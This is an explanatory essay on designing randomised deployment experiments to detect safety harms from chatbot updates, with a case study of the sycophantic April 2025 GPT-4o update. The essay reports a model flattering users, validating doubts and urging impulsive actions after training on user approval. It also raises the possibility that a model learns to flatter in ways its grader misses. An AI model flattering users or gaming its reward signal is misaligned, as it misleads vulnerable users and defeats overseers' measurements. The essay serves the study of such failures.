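The researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes and could continue for as long as they liked. Most stayed close to the minimum, but a small group went far beyond it. The researchers also could not fully enforce the chat mode. They switched voice off for the text group, but the platform still let people in the voice groups type. The study therefore compares people by the mode they were assigned, and typing in the voice groups somewhat dilutes any difference between modes.

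Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The main findings have quite different standing:

| Finding | What differed between the people or times compared | Did chance decide it? |
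|---|---|---|
| No significant effect of text or either voice | assigned chat mode | yes |
| No significant effect of personal, practical or open conversation | assigned conversation type | yes |
| Heavier users did worse | how much people chose to chat | no |
| People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it | attitude to the chatbot | no |
| Participants were less lonely after four weeks, but socialised less | start and end of the study | no |

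Only the top two rows are estimates of causal effects. The finding about heavy users can be confounded in the same way as the menu of variants at the start. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, and a divorce may lead someone both to use it more and to see fewer friends. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, describes the results on extended use and personal traits as correlations, not causal findings. The fall in loneliness over the four weeks isn't causal evidence either, because every participant had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how loneliness would have changed without one.

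The null results also need to be interpreted with caution. The three modes had about 327 people each. Without adjusting for how people felt at the start, a study with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so it could easily miss smaller effects. The researchers also analysed only the 39% of recruits who finished. The nine conditions ended up with similar numbers of people, at least 99 in each, which is mildly reassuring. But the people who finished could still differ between conditions, for example if the engaging voice kept lonely participants in the study and the distant one drove them away.

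The earlier results looked different. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that people in the voice groups were significantly less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group "when controlling for usage duration". Controlling for duration is risky because it comes after assignment and the assigned condition may affect it. In fact, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

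Suppose the engaging voice has no effect on loneliness but makes people chat longer, by half a standard deviation, and that within each group, one standard deviation more chatting goes with 0.2 standard deviations more loneliness, only because people chat more in a bad month. Comparing people with equal chatting time would then make the voice seem to reduce loneliness by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. This is because a text user who chats for an hour a day is more likely to be having a bad month than a voice user who chats as long, who may simply like the voice. It is unclear whether this explains the early results, but comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of chatting time, avoids the problem.

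Bundling also limits this study, because the engaging voice and the text mode differ in both medium and personality. If their outcomes differed, the study could not show whether the medium or the personality caused it. The two voices are easier to compare because the researchers changed only the written instructions that set the personality. No condition varied a model's training, so the study cannot show how capability or safety training affects people.

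To learn whether heavier use causes loneliness, researchers have to randomise use itself. Fréget, Reshef and Senik did so with French adults in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asking one group to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days while the other carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample as 12,365 people, split evenly between the groups. The conversation group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate more meals alone. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people give up AI for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028).

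Together these experiments make it more plausible that part of the correlation in the MIT-OpenAI study is causal, but they don't show how much. They also don't compare variants. Participants in the French experiment chose their own AI tool, so its estimate averages over the tools they chose. Differences in loneliness between users of different tools could therefore reflect who chose each tool rather than the tool's effect.

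## Designing a deployment experiment with safety outcomes

A company that wants to know whether B harms more of its users than A can run an experiment. Most of the work comes before any user sees B. The team states what it is comparing and why, decides what to randomise, freezes both variants and assigns users by a hash. It then writes down the outcomes and the analysis, exposes users in stages, and stops according to a rule it fixed in advance.

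### The contrast and the decision

A testable question specifies the alternative, the people, the period and the outcome: "If we replaced A with B for all adult users for four weeks, with the current filters in place, how would the share of users who come to harm change?" The question "Is B safer than A?" is too vague to test. If only English-speaking adults take part, the experiment estimates the effect only for them.

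The team also needs to write down how it will act on the result. For example, it could launch B if the experiment rules out a rise in harm of 0.03 percentage points or more, and otherwise keep A. If the team would launch B whatever the result, it has no reason to run the experiment.

It helps to commit to a main outcome early because safety and commercial goals can conflict. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. People may well use a safer chatbot less, so a team that picks its main outcome after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that favours launch.

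### Messages, conversations, users or organisations

Randomising individual messages gives the most units for a given number of users. It works for judging single replies, but it mixes the two variants within a conversation. If variant A encourages a delusion in one reply and variant B writes the next, nobody can tell which variant caused what follows.

Conversations are a cleaner unit for harms that begin and end in one sitting, such as instructions for making a weapon. But many chatbots remember earlier conversations, so a conversation with A on Tuesday may draw on what the user told B on Monday. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had seen cases in which user memory made sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The team could switch memory off, but it would then be testing a product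 it doesn't plan to launch.

For most safety outcomes, the user is the best unit of randomisation. Dependence and loneliness develop over weeks, and keeping each user on one variant can reveal its cumulative effect, including any effect of memory. However, this design has fewer units, and people with two accounts may use both variants.

Randomising by organisation makes sense when colleagues share a workspace and read each other's chats. It also requires the most users, because colleagues tend to have similar outcomes. Compared with randomising individual users, it multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of users per organisation and r is the correlation between colleagues' outcomes. With 50 users per organisation and a correlation of only 0.01, the team needs 49% more users.

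The analysis has to account for whichever unit was randomised. Suppose the team randomises users but analyses their messages as if they were independent. If each user sends 40 messages and outcomes within a user correlate at 0.1, the true standard error is 2.2 times the reported one, and many differences that appear statistically significant will be noise.

Rates per message can also mislead when one model's users chat more. Suppose models A and B are assigned equal numbers of users. A gives 100 harmful replies in a million messages, and B gives 110 in 1.25 million. B's rate per message is 12% lower, although its users received more harmful replies in total. Counting harmful replies per assigned user avoids this problem.

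### Freezing and assigning

Freezing the variants can be difficult because developers may keep training parts of a chatbot after launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose which model answered each query, and OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller models answered instead. A team testing such a system should hold the router fixed and record which model wrote each reply. If B's users chat more, they will reach the limit sooner and get more replies from the smaller models, which is part of the effect of launching B.

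To assign users, the team joins each user's ID to a label for the experiment and feeds the result into a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. Dividing that number by 10,000 leaves a remainder between 0 and 9,999. At first, users with remainders from 0 to 99 get B, and users with remainders from 5,000 to 5,099 form the A group. To expand the experiment tenfold, the team widens these ranges to 0–999 and 5,000–5,999, which keeps everyone already in the experiment on the same variant.

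The same ID always gives the same remainder, so a user who returns on another device still gets the same variant. Without the label, the same people would end up in the same group in successive experiments, and any lasting effects of one experiment would carry over into the next.

Counting the users in each group is a useful early check. If each user is equally likely to be assigned to either group, a gap as large as 287,000 versus 290,000 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments, so the team should look for a fault in the assignment or logging before reading any results.

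### Measuring harm

No single measure of harm is both cheap and trustworthy. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Outcome | Main advantage | Main weakness in comparing A with B |
|---|---|---|
| Graded sample of conversations | closest to what the team cares about | expensive, and graders disagree |
| Classifier flags | covers every conversation | errors may differ between variants |
| User reports | cheap, and can reveal unexpected problems | few people report, and flattered users may not complain |
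| Surveys | cover feelings that never appear in a chat | unhappy users may leave before answering |
| Later wellbeing | closest to lasting harm | slow, and many people drop out |

Experts disagree about what a good reply looks like. For *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and they agreed 71–77% of the time. If agreement is 75% and graders make independent mistakes, equally often in both directions, then each grader is right about 85% of the time, and the measured difference between variants A and B will be about 71% of the true one. Graders should also not know which variant produced a reply.

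It also matters whether an outcome describes the user or the model. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' states, which often have nothing to do with the chatbot. Random assignment balances the states users arrive with, so a higher rate with model B would be an effect of B. That effect would not necessarily be harmful, because users might trust B more and tell it things they would have kept from model A.

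The team might therefore want to count bad replies to users who show such signs. It should divide that count by all the users assigned to each variant, not just those who showed signs. If B's warmth leads people with milder problems to open up, these easier cases will lower its failure rate among users who show signs, even if it handles the hard cases no better than A.

To survey users and measure their later wellbeing, the team should contact a random sample of each group, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Paying a few thousand people to answer is usually better than showing a pop-up to millions, because only people still using the chatbot see the pop-up.

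### How many users

For an outcome that each user either has or doesn't have, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²,

where p_A and p_B are the rates on the two variants. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Take OpenAI's 0.15% as the rate on A and suppose B raises it by a fifth, to 0.18%. The numerator is 7.84 × 0.00329, the denominator is 0.0003², and the answer is about 287,000 users in each group. These are the results for several outcomes, each with the underlying rate a fifth higher on B:

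| Outcome | Rate on A | Rate on B | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.084% | 616,000 |
| Signs of suicidal planning, as flagged by an imperfect classifier | 0.220% | 0.244% | 631,000 |
| A bad reply, if one in ten users with signs of suicidal planning gets one on A | 0.015% | 0.018% | 2.9 million |

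The classifier in the third row catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Because true cases are so rare, only 55% of the users it flags on variant A are true cases. The missed cases shrink the difference between the variants from 0.030 to 0.024 percentage points, and the false flags add noise. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of other users, the team would need about 3.1 million people per group. OpenAI describes the same difficulty and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

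Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of users needed. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% takes about 1.1 million users per group.

Running the experiment for longer can help, because OpenAI's figures are weekly. If different people showed signs each week, about 0.6% of users would do so over four weeks, and detecting a rise of a fifth would take only 71,000 users per group. If the same people showed signs every week, four weeks would be no better than one. The actual overlap is presumably somewhere in between, and the company can check it in past data.

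An experiment that measures survey scores needs far fewer people because every participant has a score. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness takes about 6,300 people per group, which is still 19 times as many as each chat mode had in the MIT-OpenAI study.

### Non-inferiority margins

Suppose a small company runs its experiment with 20,000 users per group and finds 30 cases of harm on A and 40 on B. The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that B is as safe as A. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to +0.13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with B nearly doubling the rate of harm. An experiment of this size would miss a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% almost nine times out of ten. If a team treats a non-significant difference as proof of safety, it can make any model look safe by testing it on very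 few people.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team sets a margin, the largest increase in harm it would accept, and launches only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below it. A small experiment fails because its interval is too wide. With a margin of 0.03 percentage points and a harm rate of 0.15%, the team needs about 261,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of passing when B is exactly as safe as A. With a margin of 0.015 percentage points, it needs just over a million per group.

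The company has to set the margin by judging how much harm is tolerable, because no formula can determine it. Stating the margin as a number of people makes it harder to approve without thought. Among 100 million users, 0.03 percentage points is 30,000 people. The margin applies to each launch separately, so ten launches that each raised the rate by the full margin would take it from 0.15% to 0.45%. To detect such a cumulative increase, the company should sometimes compare its newest variant with a much older one.

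Guardrail metrics are outcomes that must not worsen beyond a set margin. A launch might require five of them to pass, including self-harm, psychosis and dependence. Requiring all five doesn't make it easier for a harmful variant to pass, so the team doesn't need a stricter significance threshold for each test. But it does mean that variants that are no worse will often fail. If each test has an 80% chance of passing such a variant, and the five tests are independent, the variant will pass all of them only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 70% more users.

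Teams can use qualitative guardrails alongside statistical ones. After withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when the A/B test, which compares variants among live users, looks good. The team should decide in advance who can block a launch on these grounds, because otherwise the people who want to launch will end up making the decision.

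### Getting more from the same users

Much of the variation between users existed before the experiment, and the team can subtract the predictable part of it. Let Y be a user's outcome and X something measured before assignment, ideally the same outcome a month earlier. The adjusted outcome is

Y − θ(X − average of X), with θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X).

Random assignment gives X the same expected average in both groups, so in large groups the adjustment barely changes the expected difference between A and B. It reduces the variance by a share equal to the squared correlation between X and Y. If loneliness scores a month apart correlate at 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, and the number of people needed per group falls from 6,300 to about 3,200.

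The gain is much smaller for rare events. Suppose 30% of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning in the month before the experiment show them again during it, and the overall rate stays at 0.15%. The correlation is then about 0.3, and the adjustment reduces the number of users needed per group from 287,000 to about 261,000.

Graders' time usually limits how many conversations can be graded. Suppose each group has a million conversations and the team can grade 4,000 of them. A classifier flags 1% of the conversations as high-risk, and 5% of the replies in those are bad. In the rest, 0.01% are bad. A plain random sample would contain two or three bad replies, too few to compare the groups.

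The team could instead grade 1,000 conversations from the high-risk pile and 3,000 from the rest. Each graded high-risk conversation then represents 10 conversations, and each of the others represents 330. Weighting the results by these numbers gives an estimate for all million conversations with half the standard error of the plain sample. Achieving the same precision with a plain sample would take four times as much grading.

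Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where a single bad reply adds 330 to an expected total of about 600. Spending the whole budget on conversations that look risky would therefore be a mistake. Unlike a raw count of classifier flags, the weighted estimate is right on average even if the classifier is poor or treats A and B differently, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection above zero.

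Without sampling weights, results from difficult conversations can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that error rates on its deliberately hard test conversations do not represent average use.

### Ramping up and stopping

The team can test a new model in simulation before putting any users at risk. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of how new models would have handled tasks that OpenAI employees had already given to the company's coding agent. Across 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for its predecessor. This kind of simulation can't show how a distressed person would have responded to a different reply.

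After that, the team gives B to a small number of users and increases the number in steps. The early steps can detect only large problems:

| Users per group | Smallest rise from 0.15% with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | to 0.35% |
| 100,000 | to 0.20% |
| 287,000 | to 0.18% |
| 1 million | to 0.166% |

Passing the first step therefore means only that B is probably not a disaster. Each step should last long enough for harm to appear, since dependence that takes three weeks to develop will not show up in a two-day trial. The team also has to allow for the time it takes to undo a launch. OpenAI's full rollback of the GPT-4o update took around 24 hours once it had begun.

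People will look at the results as they come in. If B is identical to A and the team tests for a difference at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, it will find a false difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential testing prevents this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Let z be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which is common in medical trials, stops the experiment the first time z passes the threshold for that look: 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The maximum sample grows by only about 3%, from 287,000 to 295,000 users per group.

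This rule requires very strong evidence to stop early, which is a drawback when the early evidence points to harm. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold of 2.41 at every look, so it stops a dangerous variant sooner but raises the maximum sample size by about 23%.

A safety team can use different stopping rules for harm and benefit, because launching B too readily may hurt people, while the risk in stopping it too readily is losing a good product. The team could use the lower, Pocock-style threshold for signs of harm and allow no early launch, however good B looks halfway through. A variant stopped early for harm will usually look somewhat worse than it really is, because the team is more likely to stop when chance exaggerates the real harm.

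Some events, such as B giving someone detailed help with a suicide plan, should pause the experiment even if z has not reached 2.41. The team should investigate such events on A just as thoroughly, or B will seem to have more of them because more people were looking.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI has published results from live tests of several models, but with too little detail for outsiders to check the design. It reported that sycophancy in GPT-5 fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users compared with GPT-4o, based on early A/B tests and a random sample of replies. Sampling replies at random does not show that users were assigned at random, but A/B tests normally assign them that way, so the comparison was probably randomised. OpenAI does not say how it assigned users, how many took part or how large the margin of error was.

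In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also reports 65% to 80% fewer undesired replies in recent ChatGPT traffic than with the August version. It doesn't say that the two versions ran at the same time. If they didn't, a change in who used ChatGPT or what they talked about could explain part of the drop.

The most informative report is on GPT-5.1, from November 2025. OpenAI measured undesired replies during A/B tests and warned that such replies were so rare, and the tests so small, that the results had "wide error bars". For GPT-5.1 Instant, compared with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, the two kinds of evidence looked like this:

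| Area | Score on hard test conversations | Result among users |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | fell from 0.944 to 0.883 | slight improvement, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | fell from 0.986 to 0.945 | worse, low confidence |
| Self-harm | rose slightly on both tests | neutral, low confidence |

For the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance got slightly worse on the test conversations but improved among users, this time with high confidence. The tests used long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models, so a model could easily do worse on them and better in ordinary use. This is a good reason to measure harm among users during a rollout.

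Reports from 2026 contain less information. In *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that it reviewed safety during "online experimentation" and observed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it also reports no increase in undesirable replies about mental health or emotional reliance. It gives no numbers for these comparisons.

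Numbers from the online experiment would have been most useful for the August update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 in simulated conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant drop from the 0.967 scored by the model it was replacing. OpenAI again observed no increase during online experimentation. The simulations may have exaggerated the problem, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. A sample size, an interval and a margin would have let readers tell which. For GPT-6 Astra, the September mental health results come from simulated conversations.

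### Consent

A company can do all this without asking anyone, and people disagree about whether it should. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. People often approved of giving everyone an untested policy A, or everyone an untested policy B, but disapproved of randomly assigning A or B to find out which was better, even when there was no reason to prefer either.

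If that reaction is a mistake, companies should feel free to experiment more. In slides for a talk of the same title, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations that can randomise often have an ethical obligation to, so that they learn what effects their policies have.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, doubt that people dislike experiments as such. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert with dairy is objectionable to 30% and so is one with peanuts, but an experiment that randomly assigns the two is objectionable to 60%. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven scenarios in which different participants had rated each policy and the experiment, and estimated how each person would have rated whichever policy they found less acceptable. The experiments averaged 3.48 for acceptability and the less acceptable policies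 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

The reanalysis left out two medical scenarios because of other suspected flaws. In one, a hospital director uses either posters or badges to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Only the experimental version reveals that the director has both and withholds one for no stated reason, which people might well object to. The original researchers did not accept that their analysis had a problem and described the reanalysis as an additional exercise that reached a different conclusion.

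The lesson for chatbots from Dietvorst and colleagues is that a company should ask whether it could defend giving B to every user. If it couldn't, randomly assigning B to 1% of users is no better for those users.

Meyer's argument is strongest when the company would otherwise launch B untested. Suppose B raises the rate of serious harm from 0.15% to 0.18%. An experiment that gives B to 287,000 people would harm about 86 more of them than A would have, while a launch to 100 million people would harm about 30,000 more. But the company could also keep A. The people given B then bear a risk so that the company can offer a new product, and it owes them a better reason than curiosity, such as evidence that B is likely to help people in some other way.

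A team can ask for consent and still make a causal comparison. It can tell people that they are in an experiment without telling them which variant they have, and randomise among those who agree. The results apply to volunteers, who may be more confident or less distressed than other users. An opt-in testing phase like the one OpenAI said it might introduce in 2025 would have the same limit, and without random assignment among the volunteers it would provide feedback but no fair comparison.

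Excluding vulnerable people, such as teenagers and anyone who has recently shown signs of crisis, protects them during the experiment. But if the company then launches B to everyone, they will be exposed to it even though the experiment didn't test how it affects people like them. The company should either keep them on A after the launch or include them in the experiment under closer supervision, with a lower threshold for stopping.

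## How deployment experiments mislead

In April 2025 OpenAI launched a version of GPT-4o after an A/B test gave favourable results, then withdrew it within days. The test may well have measured its chosen outcomes correctly, but they were the wrong outcomes for judging whether the model was safe.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). Engineers usually updated it by trying many small changes to post-training separately and then combining them in one model.

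Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, for the April update, OpenAI engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it. OpenAI had started tracking usage closely in early 2023, and by 2025 how often users returned had become an important measure of success.

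OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team also tried out each new version by hand. The team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal review. OpenAI still went ahead because the users who had tried HH liked it.

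The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April, and complaints began immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG.

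GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was the comparison in the A/B test, as seems likely, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how much harm the HH version did, because it was live for only a few days and there is no comparison group.

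### Outcomes the test left out

Random assignment supports causal claims only about the outcomes a team measures. OpenAI's A/B tests recorded thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. Even if HH did make people like the replies more and return more often, it could also have made them more deluded or reckless. Flattery may even increase both return visits and harm, since someone told that their business plan is brilliant has a reason to come back. In that case, measuring return visits more precisely would only have made OpenAI more confident in launching HH.

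Measuring harm as well doesn't fully solve this, because harm is rarer than return visits. If 40% of A's users and 41% of B's come back on a given day, a team needs about 38,000 users per group to detect the difference. It needs 287,000 per group to detect the rise of a fifth in signs of suicidal planning considered earlier. A test just large enough to show the commercial benefit will therefore usually miss the harm.

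Sycophancy would have been much easier to detect, because it is common. If, hypothetically, 5% of A's replies and 10% of B's were sycophantic, grading about 430 replies from each group, one per user, would probably have been enough. This approach is practical, and OpenAI graded a random sample of replies this way when it tested GPT-5 a few months later.

The team could have used the testers' unease to choose the outcome that the experiment failed to measure. If expert testers say that a model feels off, the team can ask them for examples and turn these into a question for graders, such as whether a reply praises the user more than the message deserves. Graders who don't know which variant wrote each reply can then answer the question for both groups, which tests the experts' concern with data from the experiment.

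### Changes that combine badly

OpenAI's April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

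A toy example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose the main signal can offset two units of pressure towards flattery, and each of three changes adds one unit. Any one or two of the changes have no effect on flattery, but all three together do. Three separate experiments would each correctly find no effect, and adding up their results would predict none for the combined model, so the team has to test the combination. OpenAI did test it, but did not measure an outcome that would have revealed the problem.

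This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams attributed the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model with one change removed at a time, but neither account describes such a test.

### Approval as both reward and result

User approval served first as a reward in training and then as a measure of success in the A/B test. If approval is the sum of usefulness and flattery, an update that loses one point of usefulness and gains three of flattery raises approval by two. Training on approval encourages such an update, which then passes a test based on approval. The test doesn't independently confirm that the update is better because, like the training, it can't separate usefulness from flattery.

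The remedy is to judge a model by at least one outcome that wasn't used in training. This is difficult because developers are tempted to use any good measure as a reward. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. It then reported that sycophancy had fallen from 0.145 to 0.052 on its offline test, and that it had also fallen in conversations with users. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the rewards and the reported results. If it did, training may partly have taught GPT-5 to flatter in ways that the grader doesn't detect.

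Outside evidence makes it likely that much of the improvement is real. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, an October 2026 Digital Trends article based on a Wall Street Journal report, describes two studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

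### Missing and miscounted users

An experiment that measures the right outcomes can still mislead if the wrong people end up in the data. The usual warning sign is a sample ratio mismatch, where the group sizes differ from the plan by more than chance would explain. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's A/B tests have one.

To check for it, let a and b be the numbers of users in the two groups and e the number expected in each. Then compute

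χ² = (a − e)²/e + (b − e)²/e.

If 1,000 users are meant to be divided evenly, a split of 506 to 494 gives a chi-squared statistic of 0.144, which is consistent with chance. With 100,000 users, the same percentages give 14.4, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in 5,000 experiments. Microsoft withholds the results of any test whose split has a p-value below 0.0005 until someone finds the cause.

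Faulty assignment is one cause. The software might put users in the wrong group or lose track of their IDs, or the team might expand the groups unevenly. Here is an example of uneven expansion, with different users each day and two identical variants:

| Day | Users on A | Users on B | Harm rate on both variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 990,000 | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| Saturday | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.20% |

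Pooling the days gives a harm rate of 0.13% for A and 0.20% for B, because nearly all of B's users arrived on the worse day. The team can avoid this by comparing users within each day or by keeping the groups equal at every step.

Filters can also remove users who were assigned correctly. Microsoft's news site MSN once increased the number of rotating cards on a page from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some people engaged so much with the extra cards that software misclassified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. When those people were restored, the result reversed.

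A chatbot company could make the same mistake with more serious consequences. Suppose variants A and B each have 50,000 users, with 75 cases of harm on A and 90 on B. A bot filter removes 400 of B's heaviest users, who account for 30 of the cases, and nobody from A. B now has 60 cases among 49,600 users, a rate of 0.12%, so it looks safer than A, whose rate is 0.15%. Whether a user stays in the data is a collider, because both the variant and the user's habits affect it.

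The check on group sizes would not catch this. A split of 50,000 to 49,600 could easily occur by chance, and the gap would have to reach about 1,100 users to cross Microsoft's threshold. When harm is rare, losing a few hundred users can reverse the result without making the group sizes noticeably different. The company should choose its filters before the experiment, base them on behaviour from before assignment, and examine the users they remove.

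A similar problem arises when analysts study only the users for whom a change mattered. If variant B shows a new crisis message and variant A doesn't, "users who saw the message" exist only in group B. Analysts can instead select users by the first message they send after assignment, which neither variant has had a chance to influence.

Some users also drop out on their own. Say the team surveys 5,000 users per group after four weeks, and 4,500 of A's users answer but only 4,000 of B's. Among those who answer, 10% in each group report becoming dependent on the chatbot. If none of the missing users became dependent, the true rates are 9% for A and 8% for B. If all of B's missing users became dependent and none of A's did, the rates are 9% for A and 28% for B.

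The unequal response rates show the problem here, but equal rates wouldn't rule it out, because the missing users might be mostly bored in group A and mostly distressed in group B. A good remedy is to choose 200 missing users at random from each group and phone or pay them until nearly all have answered. Each person sampled then represents 2.5 missing users of A or five of B, so the team can correct the estimate instead of guessing.

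### Effects that change with time

OpenAI said in its first statement about HH that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Short tests can exaggerate benefits because people enjoy trying something new. For example, B might raise daily return by two percentage points in the first week, with the effect halving every week after that. A two-week test would show an average gain of 1.5 points, but the average over a year would be less than 0.1. Short tests can also understate harm if dependence takes a month or more to build up.

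The team can see how an effect changes over time by plotting the difference between the groups against the number of days since each user started. The plot should include everyone the team assigned, or the later weeks will show only the people who liked their variant enough to stay. The team can also keep a small random group on the old variant for several months after launching the new one, which gives slow harms time to appear.

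Time probably doesn't fully explain what went wrong with HH, since users complained on the day of its release. The most vocal users may have differed from typical ones. Average approval can rise while a minority strongly dislikes the change, so the team should look at the share of very bad ratings as well as the average.

If the difference between the groups jumps on one calendar date, regardless of when users started, somebody has probably changed one of the variants. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch models from one message to the next during sensitive conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

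Turning on a system that sends sensitive conversations to another model halfway through a four-week experiment could hide a real difference between models A and B. Suppose B caused 0.04 percentage points more harm than A in the first half, all of it in sensitive conversations. If the other model handled all of those conversations in the second half, the difference would fall to zero and the overall estimate would be 0.02. That would be wrong both for B alone (0.04) and for B with the system (zero). The team should log every product change and analyse the periods separately. If it plans to launch B with the system, only the second period's results apply.

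### Picking the best of several variants

OpenAI chose HH from a handful of candidates. Picking the best of several results usually means overestimating it, because luck tends to contribute to the top result. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a company tests five new variants on 50,000 users each, and all five have the same harm rate as A, 0.15%. Each should produce about 75 cases of harm, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The lowest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 65 cases. The company would then announce that its best variant had cut harm by 13%, although the difference was due entirely to chance.

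Now let the variants really differ, so that their true expected numbers of cases have a standard deviation of 5 around 75. The measured numbers then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 8.7²), or about 10, and only a quarter of their variance is real. On average, the results are:

| | Cases per 50,000 users |
|---|---|
| Variant A | 75 |
| The winner, as measured | 63 |
| The winner, in truth | 72 |
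| The truly safest of the five | 69 |

The winner appears to prevent 12 cases but actually prevents about three. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the size of this error in three ways. One compares the winner's estimate with its own true value, a gap of nine cases here, and another compares it with the true value of the best option, a gap of six. The nine-case gap is more relevant to a launch because the company will give users the winner, whether or not it is the safest option.

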